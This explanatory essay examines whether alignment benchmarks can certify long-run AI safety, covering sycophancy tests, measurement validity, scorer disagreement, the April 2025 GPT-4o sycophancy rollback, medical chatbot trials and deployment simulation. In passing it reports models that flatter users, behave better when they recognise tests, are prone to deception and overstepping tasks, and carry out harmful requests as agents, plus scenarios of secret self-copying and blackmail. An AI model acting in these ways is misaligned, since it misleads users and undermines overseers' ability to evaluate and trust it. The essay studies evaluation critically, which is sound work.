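# Whether alignment benchmarks can certify long-run safety

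## What alignment benchmarks test and what certifying long-run safety would mean

An alignment benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, meant to show whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model behaves as its developers and users intend. Most of these benchmarks test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text in reply to a request, or prompt. They cover behaviors such as truthfulness, obedience to instructions and flattery, and a typical task consists of one prompt and one answer.

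Long-run safety is the absence of serious harm from a system's behaviour and use over months or years, including harm that builds up slowly. Levy and Perl (2026) find in *Bounding the Black Box* that the AI rules of the European Union, China and the United States share the assumption that standardized benchmarks can verify a system's safety. Whether that assumption is sound depends on what benchmarks measure and what a certificate of safety would have to show.

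### From one answer to a score

Tests for sycophancy illustrate the procedure well. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to praise, agree with or validate the user more than is warranted. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests for social sycophancy, in which a model protects the user's self-image even though criticism is due. Some of its material comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members answer "You're the Asshole" (YTA) or "Not the Asshole" (NTA). One portion of the benchmark uses only posts whose writers the forum judged to be at fault.

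In one of these posts the writer asks about having made fun of a boyfriend for not knowing what *Cake Boss*, a television show, is. When Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, put such posts to four commercial models, Google's Gemini answered this one with NTA and "a tiny 'soft YTA' warning". A second language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then acts as the grader. It receives the post, the reply and a written instruction that describes one trait, here the softening of criticism, and it returns a single digit: 1 if the reply shows the trait, 0 if it does not. Klem and Peters list Gemini's reply as an example of the trait. They repeated the procedure for 1,000 posts, and the score is the average of the digits:

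score = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

Here yᵢ is the grader's digit for post i and n is the number of posts. A score of 0.6 means the grader found softened criticism in 60% of the replies. The same replies receive separate digits for emotional validation and for accepting the user's framing of the situation.

Another measure, which needs no grader, presents the same conflict from opposite sides. In one pair, a 15-year-old asks about getting mad at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner, and in the rewritten version the mother asks about her evening out. A model that answers NTA ("not the asshole") to both has sided with whoever was asking. Cheng and colleagues found this in 48% of cases across the models they tested.

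They also checked the grader by having three people label 150 examples. The majority label matched GPT-4o's in 83% to 91% of cases, depending on the trait. GPT-4o sometimes marked advice as emotionally validating merely because it contained the word "empathetic". A published score therefore depends on the selection of posts and the grader as well as the model.

### What a certificate would have to state

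Certifying a system as safe means giving enough evidence that a stated harm stays below a stated rate, over a stated period and under stated conditions. Commercial aviation specifies all four. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airplane makers, defines the gravest harm as a failure that would cause multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane. The permitted rate is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The period is the entire operational life of all airplanes of the type, and the failure should not be expected to occur even once in that time. The conditions are that the maker builds the airplane to the approved design and that operators fly and maintain it by approved procedures.

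Even then, the FAA does not normally accept a calculation alone. It also expects engineering judgement, justified assumptions, and a design in which no single failure leads to catastrophe. It acknowledges that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, so for these it relies on controls on how the maker develops the system. Software engineers define reliability in similar terms. *Software Reliability Theory*, an overview of the field, cites a 1991 American standard that defines it as the probability that a program runs without failure for a specified period in a specified environment.

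A flattery score of 0.6 has none of the four parts. It measures how often a model softens criticism, but not whether this harms anyone. The 60% is a share of selected posts, all from people whom a forum found at fault, so converting it to a rate per conversation would require knowing how often real users send such posts. The score also doesn't specify a period or conditions of use. Like the flattery benchmark, 79% of the 210 safety benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) rely on pass-or-fail proportions.

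The law does not supply the missing parts either. Levy and Perl point out that no major regulatory framework, including the EU's AI Act, quantifies acceptable risk. They propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs for which it must hold. Engineers would then use random samples to compute an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. This clearly improves on a bare score because it separates a value judgement, for which somebody must be accountable, from a measurement. However, the method covers only failures that arise by chance, not deliberate attacks, and it gives a probability per input rather than over a period of time. If a system fails once in 100,000 conversations and holds a million conversations a day, it fails ten times a day. A one-year certificate would have to account for all the failures in that year and for any changes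 to the system during it.

### Two senses of long-run safety

A certificate of long-run safety could mean that the system keeps behaving well throughout its deployment, which is its use by real people or organisations, with its tools, memory, instructions and oversight. It could also mean that using the system is good for people.

A system's behavior does not by itself determine its long-run effects on people. A tutoring program might give patient and correct answers every day for three years while its pupils lose the habit of working problems out for themselves. Another system might begin to misbehave after an update, but its operators might catch the fault before anybody suffers. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a survey of the evidence for governments, lists the two kinds of problem separately, with loss of control under malfunctions and risks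 to human autonomy under systemic risks.

A claim of long-run safety is about a trajectory, the sequence of states that a system, a user or a society passes through over time. A benchmark measures one moment in that sequence, and usually measures only the system.

### One model in two products

Even at a single moment, the model is only part of what users meet. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour B of a deployed system as

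B = f(M, S, C)

M stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. S is the scaffold, everything a developer puts around the model in a product, such as prompts, memory, tools and interface. C is the context, which covers who uses the product, for which tasks and under what oversight.

Their example is one model used in two products for clinical decisions. When a user asks about a drug interaction, the direct product passes the question straight to the model and shows the first reply. The checking product requires the model to get the patient's history, current medication and known allergies from the user before it recommends anything. Both products use the same weights, so no test of the weights alone can distinguish them. The argument is valid, but it leaves open how much the scaffold matters in practice.

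Klem and Peters measured this by running the flattery benchmark through the developer interface, which nearly all researchers use, and again through the one the public uses. The rates below pool all measures of flattery.

| Model | Developer interface | Consumer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% |

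Three of the models flattered more in the consumer product and DeepSeek flattered less, so adding a fixed amount to a developer-interface score cannot correct it. On the paired conflicts alone, DeepSeek sided with both parties in 82.3% of pairs through the developer interface and in 43.0% through the consumer one. Klem and Peters could not determine which product feature caused the differences. Providers may also route consumers' questions to another variant of the model, which would change M as well as S.

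A small experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues suggests that the same scaffold can work on one model and fail on another. They instructed three models to state their assumptions and uncertainty and to offer ways of checking the answer. Two coders, who did not know which instructions each reply was based on, rated how well it helped with checking, from 0 to 2. On vague questions, Claude Opus 4.7's average rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. There were only 12 replies per condition, but the large difference implies that a tester cannot assess model and scaffold separately and then add up the results.

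### Where current benchmarks collect their evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort evidence about alignment into four levels:

- **Model:** what training has put into the weights.
- **Response:** the quality of outputs to fixed inputs. The flattery items belong here.
- **Interaction:** how the model takes part in a longer exchange, for example whether it asks about an unclear request or remembers an allergy that the user mentioned earlier.
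- **Deployment:** the whole system inside a workflow, with its policies, its oversight and the people who answer for it.

They argue that a claim should stay at the level of its evidence, and they audited 16 benchmarks to see where that evidence lies. Their rubric has eight parts: handling of vague requests, the user's control over how the model works, support for checking answers, memory across turns, shared understanding, the division of labour in repairing misunderstandings, adaptation to the individual user, and realism of the workflow. Two outside coders scored each benchmark on every part, giving 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was partly covered and 2 if it was explicitly measured. The coders agreed on 120 of 128 scores. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.87.

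No benchmark measured whether an answer helps the user check it. Only τ-bench, which tests models that use tools under a company's rules, earned even a partial mark for user control. Realistic data alone did not raise scores. WildBench takes its tasks from a collection of more than a million real conversations, but it scored 0 on most of the rubric because it grades single replies.

The figure of sixteen out of sixteen slightly overstates the case, because the sample includes benchmarks that one would hardly expect to score help for users. MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard test knowledge and reasoning, and JudgeBench tests graders. For HELM, a broad suite of evaluations, one coder awarded a point for checking support before the two coders agreed on 0. Vishwarupe and colleagues also concede that their rubric comes from research on human–computer interaction and that another tradition would have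 produced a different audit. The finding still holds among the benchmarks that aim at alignment, though it concerns what they score and not how well models would perform.

There is also the practical objection that response-level tests are cheap and repeatable and allow comparison between laboratories, whereas every product is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept the value of comparison and suggest testing all models inside the same few scaffolds. They also address the reply that companies already monitor their products, arguing that clicks and retention measure whether the company is reaching its goals, not whether users can check what they are told.

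None of the eight parts covers a period of weeks or months, and the formula has no term for time. Over a year, the provider replaces M, product teams revise S, and users alter C as they come to rely on the system. A benchmark gives at best a partial view of B₁, while a long-run claim concerns the whole sequence of behaviours B₁, B₂, …, B_T.

### The inferences between a score and a long-run claim

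Going from a benchmark score to a claim about people's lives years later requires five inferences. For a model with a low flattery score, they are as follows.

1. **From the score to the property in the benchmark's name.** Few softened criticisms must mean that the model flatters little, and not just that its manner is blunt.
2. **From behaviour under test to behaviour after release.** The model must act the same way inside the product, and when nothing suggests to it that a test is under way. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, which has made testing before release less reliable.
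3. **From behaviour now to behaviour later, rare failures included.** Frankness must survive updates and a long history with the same user. It must also hold across millions of conversations, where faults too rare to show up in 1,000 posts will occur.
4. **From behaviour to effects on people.** Franker replies must leave users better off, for instance readier to mend a quarrel.
5. **From short-term effects to long-term ones.** A benefit that appears after one conversation must not fade or reverse over a year of daily use.

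Doubt accumulates across the five inferences. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The 90% is invented and the real chances are unlikely to be independent, but the conclusion is never more probable than the least probable inference. Evidence can also bypass the earlier inferences. For example, a trial that follows users for months can measure effects on people directly, without a flattery score.

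### What a bad score can do

The most modest defence of benchmarks is that a bad score can stop a release, even if a good one proves little. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed that the reason was safety shortcomings, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the model had done poorly on alignment tests, proving more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to go beyond its task. OpenAI also describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that comes before any internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models.

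This asymmetry depends on how often safe and unsafe systems fail the test. Suppose 5% of safe systems fail and 50% of unsafe ones do. An unsafe system is then ten times as likely to fail as a safe one (0.50 / 0.05), while a safe system is only 1.9 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one (0.95 / 0.50). If 40% of safe systems failed instead, the asymmetry would mostly disappear, because a fail would be hardly any evidence that a system is unsafe.

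Using a bad result to veto a model's release also relies on the test measuring roughly the right thing. Klem and Peters acknowledge that some of what the flattery benchmark counts may be ordinary empathy or politeness, so a developer who held back a model on that score alone might be penalising it for those qualities. Still, false reassurance can do more harm than a false alarm, because it can expose a very large number of users to a faulty product, whereas a false alarm delays one. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, false reassurance also becomes more likely, so its bad results deserve more trust than its good ones.

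The defence leaves open who should set the threshold. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for scrapping the model but objects that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Under Levy and Perl's proposal, a public authority would set the threshold before anyone ran the test.

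## Whether safety scores measure safety

The first of the five inferences is that a benchmark's score measures the property the benchmark is named after. Psychologists had to make the same kind of inference long before AI, because nobody can observe intelligence or extraversion directly. They call such a property a construct, and they say a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is named after.

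A test-maker has to determine whether there is a single property to measure, whether differences in that property cause the differences in the answers, and whether the score separates the property from others, such as general ability. An ordinary thermometer meets all three conditions because temperature is one quantity, changes in it move the liquid in the tube, and the reading doesn't depend on the humidity.

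### Scores without an agreed unit

Yu and colleagues looked for this kind of grounding in their review of 210 safety benchmarks. They coded each benchmark by hand for the risks it covers, how it turns results into a measure of risk, and how its measurements relate to real-world events. They found that 143 benchmarks (68%) rely on single exchanges with a model, and only 79 (38%) tie their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

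Safety scores mostly lack fixed reference points like the freezing point of water, which helps make thermometer readings comparable. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, nobody knows whether its users encounter half as much harm.

Yu and colleagues suggest one partial remedy, which is to weight each failure rate by how often people make such requests:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

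In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of requests for sexual content (80.6%) and requests involving violence or extremism (84.8%). In WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots, sexual content makes up 5.93% of requests and violence or extremism 0.79%. At these rates, unrefused requests for sexual content would make up an estimated 1.15% of all requests, and unrefused requests involving violence or extremism 0.12%, almost a tenfold difference. WildChat's users are not a representative sample, so only the rough size of the gap is informative.

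Yu and colleagues treat their counts as indicative because they depend on manual coding. The review also describes how people build benchmarks, but finding out whether a particular score tracks a particular property requires looking at the answers.

### The search for a single tendency to refuse

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) did so for HarmBench, a set of prompts meant to draw harmful behavior out of a model. HarmBench is one of five benchmarks in *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues), a public leaderboard from Stanford University. The benchmarks cover six kinds of risk, including violence, fraud and discrimination, and the leaderboard averages the results into one number per model.

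Stewart and colleagues use the psychologist Denny Borsboom's strict definition of validity, under which a test measures a property only if the property exists and variation in it causes variation in the results. The property they consider is "harmful refusal", a model's tendency to decline dangerous requests. Four of the five benchmarks might measure it, but on three of these the models pass 92% to 94% of the items on average, which leaves little variation to analyse. On HarmBench the pass rate is 67%.

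They used the answers of 81 models to 398 HarmBench items and fitted item response models, which examiners use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The chance that model i passes item j is

P(pass) = σ( Σₖ aⱼₖ (θᵢₖ − bⱼₖ) )

Here θᵢₖ is the model's ability on hidden dimension k, bⱼₖ is the item's difficulty, and aⱼₖ is how sharply the item distinguishes strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns the sum into a probability. If the answers depend on a single tendency to refuse, one dimension should be enough.

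Stewart and colleagues fitted each version to 80% of the answers and predicted the remaining 20%, repeating this with five random splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower when the model gave the actual answers a higher probability.

| Version | Log-loss on held-out answers |
|---|---|
| One dimension | 0.470 |
| One dimension, plus a minimum chance of passing each item | 0.322 |
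| Three dimensions, by type of request | 0.258 |
| Seven dimensions, by type of harm | 0.255 |

A log-loss of 0.322 corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability of about 72%, and 0.258 to about 77%. The three-dimensional version beat the best one-dimensional version in all five splits.

The three types of request are direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. Abilities on the direct and embedded requests correlate at 0.79, but ability on the copyright requests correlates at only 0.45 with the direct ones and 0.60 with the embedded ones. Stewart and colleagues offer a plausible reason, which is that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorized in training, not on whether it recognizes a harmful request.

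Much of the evidence against a single tendency comes from these copyright items. Without them, two dimensions still predict better than one in every split, but log-loss falls only from 0.293 to 0.278. Stewart and colleagues concede that this doesn't establish two distinct properties. "Harmful refusal" is also their own name for what HarmBench might measure, whereas Kaiyom and colleagues chose HarmBench to measure the effectiveness of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The 81 models are not independent, because models from the same developer share training methods.

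The mix of items still affects the overall score. Copyright accounts for 100 of the 398 items and chemical or biological harm for 56, so a plain average gives copyright nearly twice as much weight, which few people would choose deliberately.

Other analyses disagree about how many properties safety scores measure. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that a single factor dominates refusals on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models on eight benchmarks and found that three factors were needed, explaining 77% of the variance, while one explained 47%. In that study, models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model also refuses harmless ones. A model may therefore get a high refusal score partly because it refuses too much.

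Refusing harmful requests may well be a fairly coherent tendency, while "safety" is not. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) supports this with a study of 56 benchmarks, in which tests that shared a label ranked models consistently for capabilities but not for safety. The study suggests that many safety concepts may inherently have several dimensions, so it doesn't treat the inconsistency as a sign that the tests are badly made.

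### One set of answers, five verdicts

A score also depends on how the answers are marked. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five harm benchmarks that all derive their categories from AI companies' usage policies. They split each benchmark into its prompts and its scorer, which consists of the judge model, its instructions, the scale and the threshold. They marked 13 open models' answers to each set of prompts with all five scorers, making 25 combinations of prompts and scorer. Each model answered each prompt once and every scorer marked that same answer, so differences between scorers cannot come from chance variation in the answers.

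The answers to the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, received these verdicts:

| Scorer | What makes an answer unsafe | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It provides some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | It is specific and convincing, not a refusal | 45% |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | It complies with a request that violates policy | 29% |
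| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | 12% |

Swapping the scorer changed a model's unsafe rate more than swapping the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 versus 0.099. This pattern held for 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small.

Strict and lenient scorers still ranked models similarly at the top and bottom. Gemma-2-IT, for example, was always among the three safest. The middle of the ranking, where a buyer would most want a comparison, was much less stable, and one model adapted for finance moved across nine positions.

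Khan and Hadfield-Menell also tested whether each harm category measures the same property across benchmarks. If respect for privacy is a real property of models, scores on the privacy prompts of two benchmarks should rank models more similarly than scores on the privacy and fraud prompts of one benchmark. For fraud, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.84, slightly above the 0.81 between fraud and other harms within a benchmark. For privacy, the figures were 0.29 and 0.69, so the choice of benchmark mattered more than the type of harm. Only four of the ten categories passed the test, all narrowly. The benchmarks may simply use different definitions of privacy. For example, a model might give a general explanation when asked how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, which some scorers penalise and others accept because it contains no usable instructions.

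Even the final arithmetic can distort a result. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. An agent is a system that carries out tasks with tools instead of only writing replies. R-Judge's headline measure, F1, gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

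F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

This beats five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

### Scores that rise with capability

To separate safety from general ability, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared the two across 26 chat models. It combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the weighted sum that varied most across the models. It then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability, with higher safety scores always meaning safer.

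Capability correlated with scores on ETHICS (82%), which tests moral judgements about everyday situations, and TruthfulQA (81%), which tests for common misconceptions. The capability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average. Capability correlated negatively with scores on a sycophancy benchmark (−67%), meaning that more capable models tended to flatter more, and with resistance to jailbreaks (−28% to −43%). Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks largely track capability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

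The choice of measure can determine whether a safety score mostly tracks accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated at 95.5% with accuracy across chat models, because its formula also rewards correct answers. A measure of calibration error alone correlated with accuracy at 20.1%.

A high correlation is not itself a defect. More capable models may really repeat fewer falsehoods, which benefits users whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties will probably improve as models become more capable, and argue that safety researchers should work on problems that won't improve this way. A comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* adds that the correlation matters less where scores barely differ between models, since deliberate safety work would still stand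 out.

Later results make the relationship look less stable. Wang and colleagues measured capability with two knowledge tests and found that it correlated at +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they enlarged the second comparison from 21 models to 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, found that the larger model was more sycophantic than the smaller one in generation 2.5 but slightly less so in generation 3.0. A correlation from 2024 is therefore weak evidence about today's models, and testers would have to measure it again for each generation.

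### Questionnaires and agents

Many benchmarks describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In one item from TrustLLM, a broad test of trustworthiness, the model plays a babysitter who must choose between keeping the child safe and exposing it to something potentially lethal. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that answers to such questions tell us little about how the model behaves as an agent.

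The inference needs two assumptions. A model's answers must carry over to its behavior inside a scaffold, with tools and memory, and that behavior must carry over from one real situation to another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the scaffold and give four reasons for doubt:

- **Inputs:** A questionnaire might tell the model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent would find the news in an email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nothing would mark it as a moral test.
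- **Outputs:** The questionnaire offers a few fixed options, while an agent builds its own course of action from many small steps, each of which may look harmless.
- **Interaction:** An agent sees the results of its actions and adapts to them.
- **Processing:** The scaffold prompts the model to plan, and supplies memories from earlier work.

The best evidence compares how the same models behave in chat and as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents, without any jailbreak. In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Some of their other evidence is weaker. For example, one scaffold raised success at a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, but this doesn't show a change in what the model is inclined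 to do, only in what it can do. They describe their case as preliminary.

Psychologists validate a questionnaire on extraversion by checking it against how outgoing people are in daily life. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose a similar check for AI safety tests. Researchers would train models to have a known dangerous tendency, put them into various scaffolds and situations, and see whether the test detects the tendency. A test that passed this check could still miss a model that hides it.

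### Narrow scores for narrow claims

A benchmark that fails as a measure of safety may still be useful as a measure of something narrower because, as Wang and colleagues stress, validity depends on how a score is used. In their results, AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, correlated at +0.72 with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, after adjustment for capability. Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation supports using AgentHarm to measure that compliance, but not safety in general. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 19 models, and the plausible range runs from +0.17 to +0.97.

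Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young likewise allow that a well-designed questionnaire may be valid for narrow risks that arise in chat. Stewart and colleagues' objection to a single HarmBench score does not rule out separate scores for direct requests, embedded requests and copyright. Even the three benchmarks that nearly every model passes support the modest claim that these models refuse almost all of those particular requests, though they can't show which model is safer. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) also regard scores as useful evidence if readers pay attention to what the scores measure and how.

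This defence works only if developers make the narrow claim. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them by standardized protocols, but that such rules often don't specify what makes an evaluation valid for a given claim. Developers can then largely choose their own prompts, scorers and thresholds. Khan and Hadfield-Menell want them to publish the full scoring set-up, the alternatives they considered, and how much the result changes under those alternatives.

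## How well tests before release forecast behaviour after it

Even a score that measures the right property describes a model only under test, and using it to forecast behaviour after release assumes that the model will act the same way. Psychologists use the term predictive validity for how well a test score forecasts a later outcome. To establish it, researchers need paired measurements from before and after release, much as a university can compare applicants' admission scores with their later grades. Few such pairs exist for AI models, so some of the evidence comes from releases that went wrong.

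### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In early 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how one of these updates made the model noticeably more sycophantic.

During training, OpenAI has a model write replies to prompts, rates them with several reward signals, and makes highly rated replies more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably favoured agreeable replies.

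OpenAI then put the updated model through its usual review. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which are benchmarks for areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. The safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The small number of users who received the model in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with those of other users, seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who tested the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style, but none of these testers explicitly flagged sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy either, although OpenAI was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

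OpenAI therefore had favourable numbers and a few uneasy testers, and it relied on the numbers. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

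A defender of benchmarks can fairly reply that no forecast failed here, because nobody had run the relevant test. A sycophancy benchmark might well have revealed the problem, and OpenAI has since added such evaluations to its release process. But somebody has to choose the right trait to test in advance, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test in that process at the time, even though it had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

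The A/B test is harder to explain away because it used the real product and real users. It recorded whether they liked the replies, and people often like flattery. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Neither statement gives the rate of sycophancy before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how large a change the tests missed.

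The episode also suggests that the common practice of testing changes one at a time can miss problems. Each component had passed separately, and the trouble appeared when OpenAI combined them.

### Medical chatbots and the people who use them

Bean, Payne and colleagues compared test performance with actual use in a randomised trial, which they published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The trial had 1,298 participants from the general public and ten medical scenarios. Some participants consulted one of three language models, while a control group had no such help. They had to identify the condition in the scenario and choose what to do about it, for example care for themselves at home or go to hospital. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with all the relevant information in a single prompt. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks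 Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, report these success rates:

| | Correct condition | Correct course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 95% | 56% |
| People using the models | 34% | 44% |

*Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* reports that people with a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than the control group, and were worse at identifying relevant conditions. It also notes that the participants were making simulated decisions and were not ill. Somebody in real pain might describe their symptoms either more or less carefully than they did.

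Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. According to a summary in Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading or false statements. The researchers concluded that existing benchmarks and simulated interactions did not predict these problems.

A better benchmark could have predicted some of them. Raman and colleagues divided the gap of 61 percentage points into parts by changing one feature of the test at a time. When the models received single messages written by patients instead of the doctors' complete descriptions, their accuracy fell from 95% to 83%. In back-and-forth conversation it fell further, to 64%. The rest of the gap lies between the models' accuracy in conversation and the participants' own answers:

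95 − 34 = 12 (patients' wording) + 19 (conversation) + 30 (people's decisions)

Testers could have found the first 31 points with a benchmark built from patients' own conversations. The other 30 depend on what people do with a reply, so testers can measure them only by studying people. Raman and colleagues present the calculation as a rough guide. The split between wording and conversation depends on which feature the analyst changes first, and it might differ in other trials.

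Testers often have a second language model play the user to avoid the cost of recruiting people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of tool use under company rules. The simulated users cooperated too readily, wrote in a uniform style and rarely showed the frustration or vagueness of real customers. Agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with people, and received more favourable feedback from them. Tests with simulated users therefore tend to make a product look better than it is.

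Newer models may still leave this gap because they often give advice before asking enough questions. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested three commercial models on four cases that open with a vague message (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). In one case the patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and only later mentions diabetes and a skipped insulin injection, which together suggest a life-threatening complication. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the models gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply.

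A short general instruction to ask before advising reduced the 9 to 0. Hua and colleagues ran each case only once per model and condition, so their counts are not failure rates. The models also corrected dangerous plans in 8 of 9 cases once the patient had stated them. Still, the instruction's effect suggests that developers can fix part of the problem in the scaffold, and that a test that starts with a complete case description would not show whether they had.

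The difficulty remains when the users are professionals. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians, access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, even though the model did well alone. Raman and colleagues describe another study in which health workers preferred notes written with a model's help, but the help did not make them better at directing tests to the patients who needed them.

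### Twenty-eight disappointing deployments

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which a system did well on a standard measure but fell short in use. They attribute the failures to three recurring mistakes.

Developers may measure something convenient instead of the real goal, which Mondal and Bhardwaj call proxy displacement. Benchmarks for coding assistants, for instance, usually measure how often the code passes its tests. In one study, about 40% of GitHub Copilot's code completions contained a known type of security weakness, whatever their pass rate. Developers may also mistake performance at one moment for a lasting benefit, or report an average that hides failures among some groups. One healthcare algorithm combined two of these mistakes by using the cost of a patient's care as a measure of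 need. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

Some examples predate generative AI. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a model that used patient records to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model did well in Epic's internal validation, but it missed 67% of sepsis cases when outside researchers tested it on hospital patients.

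The collection shows that such failures occur in several fields. It cannot show how often a good score misleads, because Mondal and Bhardwaj selected cases in which the score and the outcome diverged. An estimate would also need to include deployments that went as well as their tests suggested. The quality of the evidence also varies. For example, Mondal and Bhardwaj infer that AI-written study summaries plausibly weaken memory, but they base this on older experiments showing that people remember material better when they have to recall it, and nobody in those experiments used an AI summary.

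Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that harder and regularly renewed benchmarks are an improvement. But they object that making a test harder does not change what it measures, so a harder test of cost prediction would still not measure medical need.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

The best evidence that tests can forecast behaviour comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replaced hand-picked test prompts with a random sample of what people actually ask. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

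1. The developer samples user messages at random from recent conversations with its current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For every known kind, a grader model with fixed instructions identifies the bad replies. Their share of all the replies is the forecast.
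5. After release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the actual rate with the forecast.

To forecast how often a new model will misbehave once people are using it, testers have it continue conversations that people had with the old model and measure how often it misbehaves in them.

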